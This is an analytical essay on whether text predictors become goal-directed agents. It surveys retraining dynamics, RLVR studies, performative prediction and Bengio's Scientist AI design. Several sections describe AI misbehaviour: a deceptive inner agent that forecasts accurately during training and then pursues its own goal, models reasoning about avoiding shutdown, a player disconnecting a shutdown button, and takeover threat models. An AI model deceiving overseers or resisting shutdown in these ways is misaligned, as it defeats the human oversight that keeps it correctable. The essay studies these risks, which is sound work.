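Hanna and Ameisen based a definition of planning on this experiment. A model plans for a word if an internal representation of that word causes the model both to write it later and to choose earlier words that fit it. In their simplest test, a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose between "a" and "an". Among five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called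 for it. Suppressing the representation of the noun made "an" less likely, and amplifying it fivefold corrected many failures. Planning further ahead was rare. The larger models completed couplets with a correct rhyme more than half the time, but they seldom chose the earlier words in the line to fit a rhyme selected in advance.

A pure predictor would pass the test with "a" and "an". The probability that the next word is "an" is the probability that the word after it begins with a vowel sound, so a predictor needs some estimate of the second to get the first right. Here, planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense is part of accurate prediction.

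If planning came from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, it should appear only after that training. Nainani and colleagues checked this by comparing the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which had learned only to predict text, with the version tuned to follow instructions. In 60 short programming tasks that the tuned model solved, they looked for representations of a later piece of code that affected the code before it. They could classify the tuned model's method in 24 of these tasks. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones.

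The base model was often planning as well, but less effectively. In one task it was preparing for two incompatible formulas at once, and when the researchers suppressed the wrong one, it wrote the right one. They conclude that tuning refines existing planning rather than creating it. The researchers included only tasks that the tuned model solved, which exaggerates the gap between the models. The models are also very small, and the comparison is weak evidence about reinforcement learning on long tasks, where one would most expect goals to form. But it does show directly that a network trained only to predict text was doing this kind of planning.

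### The same content, wanted or assumed

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is raining or wanting the box to be on the target. He proposes "thought logging" as a long-term challenge, which would mean keeping a running record of all the relevant attitudes in a system. Arghal and colleagues present their work on maps and plans as a step in this direction.

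An attitude has a content, such as "the box is on the target", and a type, such as belief or desire. Probes are good at finding contents, but to separate agents from predictors, the log would have to record the correct type. An agent wants the box to be on the target, an observer may expect it to end up there, and a goal-conditioned predictor assumes that it will in order to predict the next push. A probe trained to detect the content could respond the same way to all three.

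Expectations and desires differ in how the system uses their content. If the box gets stuck, an expectation should weaken, while a desire should persist and lead to a different push. The assumption in an acting predictor behaves like a desire here, because conditioning holds it fixed whatever happens and the predicted pushes change to fit it. So a log that assigned types by these effects alone might record a desire in both systems.

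Rajcic and Søgaard, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a different difficulty for all attempts to find goals inside a system. They argue that a goal may lie partly outside it. A mouse may be searching for cheese but register only that it is after something yellow, so a complete record of its internal states would contain no reference to cheese. A defender of thought logging can reply that the record would still be useful, because we could use it to predict correctly that the mouse will run to a yellow stone.

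The log would be more useful if it also recorded the system's estimate of how common each action is. An experimenter could then change that estimate while leaving the estimated chance of success alone. In the canal example, if the experimenter set a predictor's estimate to half of all crews using the canal, its forecast should rise from about 10% to 67%. An agent whose only goal is to arrive would already be taking the canal and would keep taking it.

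## Training a predictor on its own successes

An experimenter could edit a predictor's estimate of how common each action is, but ordinary training on the predictor's own runs also changes that estimate. The predictor of successful voyages chose the new canal about 10% of the time. If its developers repeatedly retrain it on its own voyages and ask it for successful ones, it chooses the canal 17% of the time, then 30%, and 63% after five rounds. Each round doubles the odds of the canal because ships that take it are twice as likely to arrive.

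### The repeated operation

Each round has three steps:

1. The developers condition the model on success, and it forecasts the next action at each point.
2. They carry out these forecasts in the real environment and record how each run ends.
3. They retrain the model on the recorded runs, so that its forecast for an ordinary run now matches what it has just been doing.

If the training is perfect, Bayes' rule gives the policy after each round:

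πₖ₊₁(a|s) = πₖ(a|s) × Pₖ(success | s, a) / Pₖ(success | s).

Here πₖ is the policy after k rounds, and Pₖ gives the probabilities when πₖ makes every choice. This is the h-transform for actions again, except that the chance of success now comes from the latest policy instead of a fixed reference process.

The difference matters in the three-cards game, where three diamonds always win and opening with a heart wins half the time. A predictor of random players, asked to win, at first opens with a diamond a third of the time. In its own games it always follows a diamond with two more, so once it has learned from them, its estimated chance of winning after a diamond rises from 1/4 to 1. Each further round makes it more likely to open with a diamond. After k rounds, the probability that it does so is 1/(1 + 4(1/2)ᵏ).

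| Rounds | Opens with a diamond | Games won | KL divergence from random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 2.05 |

At the third round, the predictor plays the coherent policy described earlier, and it keeps improving after that. Longer games take more rounds to learn. If winning requires ten diamonds in a row, the chance of opening with a diamond doesn't reach one half until the ninth round.

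### What retraining guarantees

The chance of success never falls from one round to the next. If q is the chance of success after an action, with later choices held fixed, the old policy succeeds with probability E[q], averaged over its own actions. The new policy weights each action by q, so it succeeds with probability E[q²]/E[q], which is higher by Var(q)/E[q]. For the first card, q is 1/4 or 1/2, so the chance of winning rises from 3/8 to 5/12. Better later choices then raise it to 2/3. Improvement stops only when all the actions the policy still takes have the same chance of success.

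Douglas and colleagues also prove that the policies converge to an optimal one if the starting policy gives every action some probability in every state. The condition is necessary because the operation only multiplies probabilities, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for an older method with the same form of update, and its proof allows random transitions.

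The condition is hard to meet in practice. If a predictor of the ten-card game learns from 100 random games, there is a 91% chance that none of them contains ten diamonds, in which case the predictor may never try ten diamonds.

In a third result, Karwowski and Douglas prove that in deterministic environments, k rounds of retraining give the same policy as conditioning the original model once on a reward multiplied by k. Multiplying the reward by k raises each run's chance of passing the test to the kth power, as if the run had to pass k times. The card game counts as deterministic because only the final payout is random. In it, three diamonds keep a weight of 1, while each of the four sequences that begin with a heart gets a weight of (1/2)ᵏ, which gives the formula above. The policy after k rounds is therefore also the best one for an agent whose penalty for departing from random play is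 1/k of its original strength.

In a deterministic environment, the limit is therefore the original process filtered to keep only the runs with the best possible outcome, in their original proportions.

Karwowski and Douglas give another description that also holds in random environments. Instead of retraining the model, one can keep the original prior policy and give each action a reward bonus equal to the log of its probability in the previous round. The bonus is larger for actions that were more likely, so habits from one round act as preferences in the next.

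### When luck plays a part

With a yes-or-no goal in a random environment, retraining still improves the policy, but it is no longer equivalent to conditioning once on a sharpened reward. Suppose action A always has a 60% chance of success, while action B leads with equal probability to certain success or certain failure. If both actions start out equally likely, two rounds of retraining raise A's probability to 59%, because each round samples the environment's randomness again, giving A a weight of 0.6² and B a weight of 0.5². Conditioning once on the doubled reward lowers A's probability to 42%, because it also reduces A's weight to 0.6² but leaves the weight of B's certain success unchanged.

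When rewards are graded, training a predictor on its own successes can lower its expected total reward. Karwowski and Douglas state that this never happens, but their proof concerns the probability of success, which can rise while expected reward falls. In the earlier choice between a certain reward of −1 and a gamble on 0 or −4, each round of training multiplies the odds that the system gambles by 1.38. After ten rounds it gambles 96% of the time, and its average reward has fallen from −1.50 to −1.96.

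Štrupl and colleagues avoid this by weighting each run by its reward, shifted to be positive, rather than by the exponential of the reward. Adding 5 to every reward gives the safe action 4 and the gamble an average of 3. The odds of the safe action then grow by a third each round, and its probability reaches 95% after ten rounds.

Developers might also train the model only on successful runs. It would still learn the same actions, because the frequency of each action among successful runs is exactly the conditioned policy. But it would no longer learn how often each action fails, so it would predict a certain win after a heart. If the developers then used the model to simulate the next round of games instead of playing them, the policy would stop improving. Every simulated game would be a win, so conditioning on winning would remove nothing, and a predictor trained on random players' wins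 would keep opening with a diamond a third of the time.

Another method relabels each run with the goal it reached, so that every run counts as a success at something. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows that chance can prevent this method from converging to the best policy, and can even make a good policy worse. In its example there are two goals and two actions, and each action reaches its own goal with probability 0.6 and the other goal otherwise. The best policy always picks the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time. After one round of relabelling and retraining, a system that started with this policy picks the matching action only 60% of the time, and its success rate drops to 52% and stays there. Relabelling discards the goal that each run was aiming for, so the prior policy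 for the next round is the average over both goals. That average always gives each action a probability of one half, so improvements never accumulate. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, 2025) gives explicit estimates of how the convergence of such methods depends on the environment's transition probabilities.

### Two rounds of tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on their small tic-tac-toe transformer. In each of two rounds, they had the model play 10,000 games against a random opponent, asking it to win, and then trained it on those games. They repeated the experiment four times. The table gives the model's average scores when it moved first, and its incoherence, which they measured as the KL divergence between its play when asked to win and when not asked.

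| Stage | Score when asked to win | Score when not asked | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.57 | 4.48 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.73 | 4.05 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.77 | 4.63 |

In theory, a model retrained on games it played when prompted to win should play the same way without the prompt, so its unprompted score should equal the prompted score from the round before. The two scores were close after the first round (0.73 against 0.71) but further apart after the second (0.77 against 0.82).

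The incoherence should eventually approach zero, but it ended slightly higher than it began. Two rounds are too few to refute the theorem. Even in the three-cards game, where the calculation is exact, the divergence for the first card rises from 0.057 to 0.059 before falling to 0.057 and then 0.044. The experiment is evidence that retraining improves play, but not that it produces the predicted convergence.

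The model never moved second in the retraining games, and only some of the gains carried over when it did. As second player, it scored 0.68 when asked to win, up from 0.62, but its unprompted score slipped from 0.33 to 0.32.

### Language models and checkable answers

Developers now train language models in much the same way, using reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Without outside randomness, a single perfect round of conditioning would leave only correct answers, in their original proportions, and further rounds would change nothing. Real training takes many small steps because nobody can compute the conditioned model exactly.

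Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the ideal result for GRPO, a common training algorithm, with a KL penalty of strength β. After any number of rounds, the ideal policy is the original model with all correct answers to a problem multiplied by one factor and all wrong answers by another. Since the penalty always refers back to the original model, success levels off instead of growing without limit. If p₀ is the original success rate on a problem, the final rate p satisfies, apart from a tiny correction term,

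p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp(1 / (β√(p(1 − p)))).

For example, with β = 1, an initial success rate of 20% settles at about 68%. A problem that the original model never solves stays unsolved. Mroueh trained a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics problems, and its average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%, but the rate hardly changed on problems it had never solved.

Best-of-n selection gets a similar effect without training, by sampling n answers and keeping the best. If one answer in five is correct, ten samples include a correct one 89% of the time. Karwowski and Douglas see the choice between best-of-n and retraining as a matter of when to do the computation. With a pass-or-fail check, best-of-n also leaves the relative frequencies of different correct answers unchanged. Under these results and the KL-penalty theorem, an ideally trained model is a reweighted version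 of the original predictor.

Several studies test whether real training does more than this reweighting. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) measures pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Trained models do better when k is small, but their base models overtake them when k reaches the tens or hundreds. This can happen if training raises success on one problem from 50% to 100% but lowers it on another from 2% to zero. With one attempt at each problem, average success rises from 26% to 50%. With 100 attempts at each, the base model averages 93%, while the trained model still averages 50%.

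Ideal reweighting would never make the model unable to solve the second problem, so a decline at large k suggests that real training also discards rare correct answers. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that the current training recipe mostly preserves the range of problems the base model can solve rather than expanding it.

The finding is disputed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by faulty reasoning. When the reasoning must also be correct, the trained models do better than the base models at every k. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training can first shrink a model's range and later expand it. Early on, the model mostly samples options that have already earned rewards and seldom tries potentially better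 ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that under standard training a model learns nothing from problems it fails on every attempt, but argues that a curriculum can take it beyond its original range.

Some of the improvement may not depend on rewards. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) samples from a base model as if each complete text's probability had been raised to a power and rescaled, which favours texts that were already likely under the model. With a power of 4, two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% become 84% and 16%. This matched a leading reinforcement-learning method on single attempts, with no further training and no checker. But in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) trained models to match this sharpened distribution more faithfully and found noisy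 gains that depended on the model and task. They think the benefit comes from finding likely texts, not from matching the distribution.

These studies measure problem-solving, and a model could get better at solving problems without pursuing goals in any new way. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) look for signs of goals that would be useful for many purposes, such as avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. They gave the same 76 prompts to 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, and used another language model to judge the answers. The share of answers with such signs was 25% after training on example answers and 38% after training on preferences. It peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 12% by the end. They tested a larger model of the same family at only two stages, and the share was 36% after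 training on example answers and 22% at the end of reinforcement learning.

In these models, more reinforcement learning did not steadily produce more of this reasoning. Alparslan and colleagues point out that checking a mathematics answer gives little direct incentive to seek resources or avoid shutdown. But the comparison starts from a model that had already learned from example answers, not from the pure text predictor. Two judges also disagreed on almost half the answers at the peak. The scores measure what the model writes, so a fall could mean that it has fewer such goals or that it expresses them less often.

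### Whether the system stops being a predictor

On one reading, the system never stops being a predictor. In a deterministic environment, the policy after any number of rounds is still the original process conditioned on success, only with a stricter standard for success. In the card game, the divergence from random play grows from 0.52 after the first round towards a limit of 2.08, without any jump. The system can also be described as an agent with a penalty from the first round onwards, and only the strength of the penalty changes. Anyone who says the system becomes an agent at the tenth round therefore has to explain why it wasn't one at the first.

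On the other reading, retraining the system on its own runs changes what its choices depend on. The original predictor avoided diamonds because other people wasted them, but the retrained one plays diamonds because they win when it plays them. This is close to the definition of a goal-directed agent, although the training process selects the moves, and a frozen copy may only repeat them. The goal also moves from the request into the weights. The tic-tac-toe model, for example, began to play better without being asked to win. The system is still a predictor, but it now predicts its own behaviour and gets worse at its original job of predicting other players. Half of the random players who open with a diamond play a heart next, but after a single perfect round of retraining the model gives that move a probability of zero.

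The first reading is right that the policies show no threshold, and a clerk could copy any round's policy into a table. But the second points to a real difference in how the system learns, which a tester can check for while training continues. Suppose the canal is too shallow for the tracker's own ship, although other crews pass through safely. A tracker that learns from other crews will keep steering into the canal, however many of their voyages it studies. One that learns from its own voyages will stop using the canal after it runs aground there and its developers retrain it.

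## Arguments that a pure predictor becomes an agent

Several writers argue that a good enough pure predictor would acquire goals, even though its developers adjust it only to make its forecasts match recorded data. A tennis player can predict that she will lose a match, or she can decide to lose it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a philosophy paper, notes that these are different things, though both leave her with much the same view of her future. Unlike a pure predictor, the predictors in earlier sections had help moving from prediction to decision, because someone asked them for success or retrained them on their own successful runs.

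### Choosing what to compute

A forecaster with limited time has to choose which calculations to run. Suppose the harbour tracker has time for one more before its forecast is due. Modelling the tide would cut its expected error from 5 km to 2 km, while modelling the wind would cut it only to 4 km. If the tracker compares these figures and picks the tide, it selects a calculation because of its expected effect on accuracy. That fits the definition of a goal-directed agent, although the goal is very narrow.

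Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Dreams of Friendliness* that an AI that only answers questions would still need goals. Such a system has to plan how to acquire knowledge, pick out what matters in its data, and find a good answer among an enormous number of possible ones. Nearly every possible arrangement of a computer's memory would fail at this, so some powerful process must steer the machine towards the few that succeed. The goal of answering questions then produces subgoals, such as getting information and improving the system's own program. Yudkowsky thinks people miss this because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. He accepts that a safe question-answerer may be possible, but thinks building one is a hard problem.

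But much of that steering could happen during training. If the tide nearly always matters most near the coast, training can build in a habit of modelling it first, so the finished tracker doesn't compare possible calculations. *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best fits the data will probably choose calculations by their consequences anyway, because this works in many more situations than fixed habits do. That seems plausible for hard forecasts, but choosing calculations is still very different from acting on the world.

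Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, spell out the steps that would fill the gap. Most goals are easier to reach after taking control of humanity and its resources, and the part of the predictor that directs its attention would notice this and do it. Their reply concerns what that part would believe about its own choices. Two beliefs fit all its experience:

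- Its choices affect only the calculation in progress, which ends when the forecast comes out.
- Its choices also affect a computer on Earth and, through it, the outside world.

During training, no choice of what to compute has visibly changed anything outside before the forecast was finished, so the first belief never fails. It is also simpler, because the second needs extra rules for how the world would respond to every choice the part could make, including those it never makes. Detailed knowledge of the Earth doesn't supply these rules, because the Earth's history contains only the choices actually made. A system that favours simple explanations would therefore settle on the first belief and have no reason to try to influence the outside world.

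The reply works well for a predictor that receives data, calculates and stops, but less well for one that can search the web or run programs while preparing a forecast. The second predictor's choices have outside effects that it can observe before it finishes, so the first belief no longer fits its observations.

### Agents that might form inside a predictor

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how training could produce an inner agent whose goal has nothing to do with the task, a possibility they called deceptive alignment. In Cohen and Hutter's version for predictors, two kinds of network could fit the same training data. One only predicts how a person would behave. The other contains an agent with its own goal, which understands that training will change it if its forecasts are poor, so it forecasts accurately during training and pursues its goal afterward. No test of accuracy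 during training could distinguish the two networks.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper claims only that this might happen, and that its examples involve reinforcement learning. The first of their two objections in the case of predictors is that the inner agent needs beliefs that training does nothing to encourage. It has to believe that it will persist after the next update to the network, whereas an inner planner that helps with forecasts needs to consider only the current calculation.

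Their second objection is that the agent could not protect itself from being removed by training. The network must contain a part that works out what a person would do, and during training the agent only approves that part's answer. They argue that training would tend to replace the agent with something that always approves, or use its parameters for something more useful. They compare this to a network that learns to identify both pictures and music. If its developers stop training it on music, that ability fades as the shared parameters specialise in pictures.

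They admit that this second objection depends on the network's design, and is harder to make where the agent shares parameters with the part that forecasts. It also implies a gradual decline, so an inner agent might survive if training ended early enough. But it does point to a disadvantage that the deceptive network has and the honest one doesn't.

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, whose lead author is also Hubinger, is fairly optimistic about pure prediction. Its list of what a language model could turn out to be includes an agent that seeks long-run accuracy and a deceptive agent that seeks power. But it describes deceptive agents as relatively unlikely to come from training on text alone, and prediction as the easiest known objective to instil because it is so simple.

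Another possibility, which Cohen and Hutter attribute to Paul Christiano (2016), is that agents within the predictor's hypotheses could manipulate its forecasts. A very general predictor considers many possible explanations of its data, and some of these describe worlds with intelligent inhabitants. The inhabitants might guess that someone is using their world to make forecasts, broadcast data that match ours, and then insert a false forecast at a critical moment to serve their own interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that the inhabitants would have to select our world from some range of worlds worth influencing. They argue that an explanation that selects our world directly from that range, without the inhabitants, is simpler, so the predictor gives it more weight.

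### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can change the event it describes, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose an office publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If the published figure is below 50%, customers leave their money in the bank, and the bank has a 30% chance of failing. If the figure is 50% or more, they rush to withdraw it, and the bank has a 99% chance of failing. The table shows the forecaster's average surprise, where surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Lower is better.

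| Published chance of failure | Actual chance | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.76 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.61 |
| 60% | 99% | 0.51 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 |

Two of these forecasts, 30% and 99%, are fixed points, meaning that each is exactly accurate once published. Both are honest, but the 99% forecast, which ruins the bank, scores far better. Even the inaccurate 60% forecast scores better than the accurate 30% one, because a panic is much easier to predict than an ordinary year.

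*Predictors as Agents* imagines a system that forecasts the video from a camera in an AI laboratory, where the staff consult the forecasts. Bob, a staff member, suspects Alice of plotting against him. If the system forecasts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. The paper originally concluded from cases like this that a powerful predictor would steer events, because it would choose, from several self-consistent forecasts, whichever led to the most predictable future.

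The author later retracted this. Suppose the model gives one fixed point a probability of 70% and the other 30%. Its forecasts then produce futures in those proportions, and it learns to match those futures. It may get better at predicting the details of the second future, but that doesn't make it produce that future more often. The proportions stay the same or drift, and probably end up favouring whichever fixed point is simpler for the model to learn.

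In the bank example, the outcome depends heavily on the training method. Suppose the office moves its forecast halfway towards the observed failure rate each year. Starting from 40%, it publishes 35%, then 32.5%, and approaches 30%. Starting from 60%, it publishes 79.5%, then about 89%, and approaches 99%. The starting point determines which rate the forecast approaches, and the better score at 99% has no influence. But if the office tries a different forecaster in each of two similar cities and keeps the one with the lower error, it will keep the one that causes panics. The office has then selected a forecaster for its effects on the world, although nobody intended this.

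Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this difference in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* using a simple test, modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, in which accepting a lower reward now leads to a better situation at the next step. A learner rewarded only for immediate results should refuse the lower reward. When an outer training loop compared learners and copied the more successful ones, some learned to accept it. Some systems using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, also did. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept moving learners between environments, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. In a simulated recommendation service, strong outer loops also improved results by changing which users the service had.

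These results support both the original worry and its retraction. Training a predictor to match records doesn't in general favour the more predictable future, but selecting among predictors by their real-world accuracy does. Hudson accepts that a predictor able to influence the world through more than its predictions could make its forecasts more accurate, but notes that by default its only action is to make predictions.

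Accuracy alone doesn't determine which fixed point an honest forecaster publishes. The choice must also depend on something else, such as the forecaster's starting point, an accident of training or a deliberate rule. That choice affects the bank even if the forecaster has no preference about what happens to it.

### Predicting people and other agents

Much of the text that language models learn from describes or records people pursuing goals. Predicting it well requires some grasp of those goals and of how people plan. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that a capable model must represent much of the world around an author, because what people write depends on their circumstances. The essay *Simulators* (2022) distinguishes the model from the characters it produces. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, similarly describe a chatbot as playing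 a part. On this view, a model can produce the words of a scheming character without scheming itself.

In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system that can simulate a person's means-end reasoning must itself be able to reason that way. The chess network described earlier supports this claim, since it learned to look ahead by predicting the results of a search. But the argument implies a risk of takeover only if the system also uses this reasoning to pursue goals of its own. Cohen and Hutter object that a planning routine needs to be given a goal, a set of available actions and an account of their effects. Given the goal of manufacturing computers, for example, it might return a list of emails and bank transfers, but no computers get made unless someone sends the emails and makes the transfers. A predictor uses the routine's output only to forecast what a person would do.

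Cohen and Hutter add that people usually plan well but a little lazily, so a routine that predicts people doesn't need plans that would seize every available resource. David Krueger had suggested in 2019 that "achieve X in the best possible way" might be a simpler explanation of some behaviour than "achieve X as a person would". Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit all its data, and that an explanation in which the recorded people act like perfect optimisers in a few situations and like people in the rest would be more complicated than one in which they always act like people.

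Their most general argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they had it, so a system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human. This is a good reason to expect ordinary behaviour in ordinary situations. The argument is weaker for situations that no human has faced, because there is no record of what people would do with powers they have never had.

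The argument also depends on whom the system imitates. In a story by Gwern Branwen, a model comes to believe that it is a character in a tale about superintelligence, and acts accordingly. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author can describe a fictional takeover but can't write a plan that would work in reality. A predictor of capable AI systems doesn't have this limit, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats this as the main danger. A model might, unknown to its users, predict the output of a malicious AI, and accurate prediction would then be harmful.

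A predictor is more likely to predict the output of a capable AI when its users ask for unusually good results. Suppose users condition a model on the existence of a complete solution to a famous research problem. The model estimates a one-in-a-million chance that people would write one this year, and a one-in-100,000 chance that a hidden, far more capable AI would. Given that the solution exists, the odds are ten to one that the AI wrote it, so the model writes what it would expect from that AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes asking for the work of humans in a world without such AI systems, though humans must still be plausibly able to fulfil the request.

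In this case the danger comes from the agent that the model predicts. The predictor itself need not have goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* supposes that it is myopic, which means it makes each forecast as accurate as possible without trying to make later ones easier. Such a system would not take over the world's computers to improve its forecasts unless it was predicting an agent that would.

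### Indifference and its limits

*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, by the pseudonymous writer porby, argues that an ideal predictor has no goals in the world. It distinguishes goal-seeking in the text a model produces from goal-seeking by the model itself. An ideal predictor outputs the correct probabilities given its input. To steer later events, it would have to move some probability away from the correct value, which would make it less accurate. It therefore cannot have any further goal, including staying switched on. Porby calls such a system goal-agnostic.

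The argument is sound for a perfect predictor, but the penalty for a small deviation can be tiny. If the correct probability of a word is 0.30 and a model gives it 0.35, its average surprise rises by 0.006 nats. In an imperfect model, a deviation that small is easy to mistake for ordinary error. Many such deviations could add up to a large effect on a conversation, though they would need to be coordinated. Porby also assumes away self-fulfilling forecasts, which are the cases where a predictor can influence events without losing accuracy.

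Goal-agnosticism also doesn't make the outputs safe. Porby stresses that an ideal predictor could still write dangerous instructions if those were the likely continuation. The claimed advantages are that this is less likely to happen by accident, and that the predictor has no reason to hide what it is doing from researchers who examine its internals. Porby suspects that common forms of fine-tuning already damage these properties, because GPT-4's probabilities on one set of test questions became less reliable after fine-tuning. The drop in reliability could be a side effect of the method and doesn't show that the model acquired goals.

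*Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* (Raymond Douglas, 2024) extends the case to predictors that act. In its Shutdown Game, a player tries to get a high score in a video game. In 1% of games, a supervisor presses a button that ends the game and reduces the score to zero. The player can disconnect the button, and an agent that optimizes only for a high score should do so immediately. Suppose one in a thousand recorded players disconnected it. Disconnecting the button raises the chance of a high score by only about 1%, so a predictor conditioned on a high score can play well while disconnecting it in just 0.101% of games, compared with 0.1% for the recorded players.

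Readers of the post raised two objections. One is that people will ask for scores higher than any in the records. If a score is 10,000 times more likely with the button disconnected, the same calculation puts the probability of disconnection at 91%. The other is about retraining the system on its own successes. Each round would multiply the odds of disconnecting by 1.01, so the odds would be even after about 690 rounds.

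Douglas acknowledges that the result depends on the training data. The predictor leaves the button alone because the recorded players did, and it would disconnect the button if they usually had. Its behaviour in this game is therefore poor evidence about whether it has a goal.

### A predictor designed to have no stake

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have tried to design an AI with this indifference. Their Scientist AI, proposed in 2025, would understand the world without preferring any particular future. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say that agency depends on goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances (ways of acting on the world). They aim to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

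Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in three parts.

1. Before training, a program converts most texts into statements about who said what. "The bank is safe" becomes "the bank's director said that the bank is safe". Whether the bank is safe is a separate question, to which the predictor assigns a probability. The conversion is meant to stop it from adopting the aims of the people whose words it learns from.
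2. Training fits the predictor to a fixed set of data. No adjustment, and no choice between versions, may depend on what happens when people use the forecasts. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. It rules out the contest between the two cities' forecasters.
3. A separate program decides which answers to release. It asks the predictor how likely each answer is to cause specified harms, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

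For self-fulfilling forecasts, the predictor treats publication as an intervention and calculates what would follow from each possible announcement. In the bank example, it would give a 30% chance of failure if 30% is announced and a 99% chance if 99% is announced. Someone or something must still choose between these forecasts, but the separate program does so outside the network, using a written rule that people can inspect.

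Their safety theorem considers all the predictors that training could produce and bounds the chance of getting a dangerous one:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the data, before training has favoured any of them. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

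They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a plan succeeds only if the predictor underestimates the danger on 30 separate questions, and a random predictor has a one in ten chance of doing so on each. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 30 is one in 10³⁰. But a single flaw could cause all 30 errors. If one predictor in a million has such a flaw, R is at least about one in a million, however many questions the plan involves. They expect C to be small as well, since nothing in training rewards harmful effects. This is reasonable, but the theorem assumes a limit on C without proving it.

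Bengio and colleagues exclude a lot from their guarantee, including honest mistakes, misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. They specify what the conversion of texts has to achieve but don't give a finished method. They also acknowledge that the network may contain beliefs it can't express in words.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises three further objections. The first is that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might describe a plan that includes building an agent. This objection is about what people do with a correct answer, and it applies to any system that gives good advice. The second is that the system might fail to learn what causes what, since observation can't settle this without further assumptions. A predictor can learn from experiments that other people have recorded, though someone still has to choose which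 experiments to run. The third is that the system may learn to play malicious characters if it learns from human writing. The conversion of texts is an attempt to deal with this.

Bengio accepts that there is demand for agents. In an interview with Wiblin, he says his earlier presentations focused too much on predictors without goals, and that in the short term such a predictor could improve the monitoring of untrusted agents. A system that combined a predictor with an agent would act on goals, but its developers could identify the part that contained the goals.

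### What the equivalences can support

The equivalence proofs show that a predictor of a goal-reaching process becomes a controller once someone carries out its forecasts, provided that it conditions on success and that what it controls is correctly separated from chance. The proofs concern the probabilities of actions and assume nothing about how the system came to produce them, so they can't show that training for accuracy gives a system preferences about what happens. The edited film of the corridor, for example, has the same statistics as an optimal controller's runs, although a film has no preference about whether the walkers arrive.

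People who say that predictors become agents may be making any of three claims, and the proofs bear on them very differently.

The weakest claim is that a predictor's outputs resemble an agent's. This is true whenever the predictor accurately forecasts an agent, and the proofs extend the claim to processes with no agent, such as fair-coin walks that happen to reach a door.

A stronger claim is that the predictor and the equipment that carries out its forecasts together form an agent. The proofs support this, but whether the combination is an agent depends on how the whole system is set up. For example, a harbour tracker connected to a rudder adapts to a new route only if it receives current information, and the crew can change its destination setting. For safety, this claim may matter as much as any claim about the network itself, because a ship steered into a pier does the same damage whether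 or not the tracker has goals.

The strongest claim is that the predictor itself has goals, so that it would give a less accurate forecast to bring about an outcome. The proofs provide no evidence for this. A tester could look for such goals in a case where only one forecast is correct but a false one would have a useful effect. Suppose a storm will arrive with probability 80% whatever anyone says, and more ships will sail if the harbour announces 40%. The tester asks for one forecast that the harbour will publish and another that nobody will read until the storm has passed. A system that forecasts 80% in private and 40% in public is giving up accuracy for an effect.

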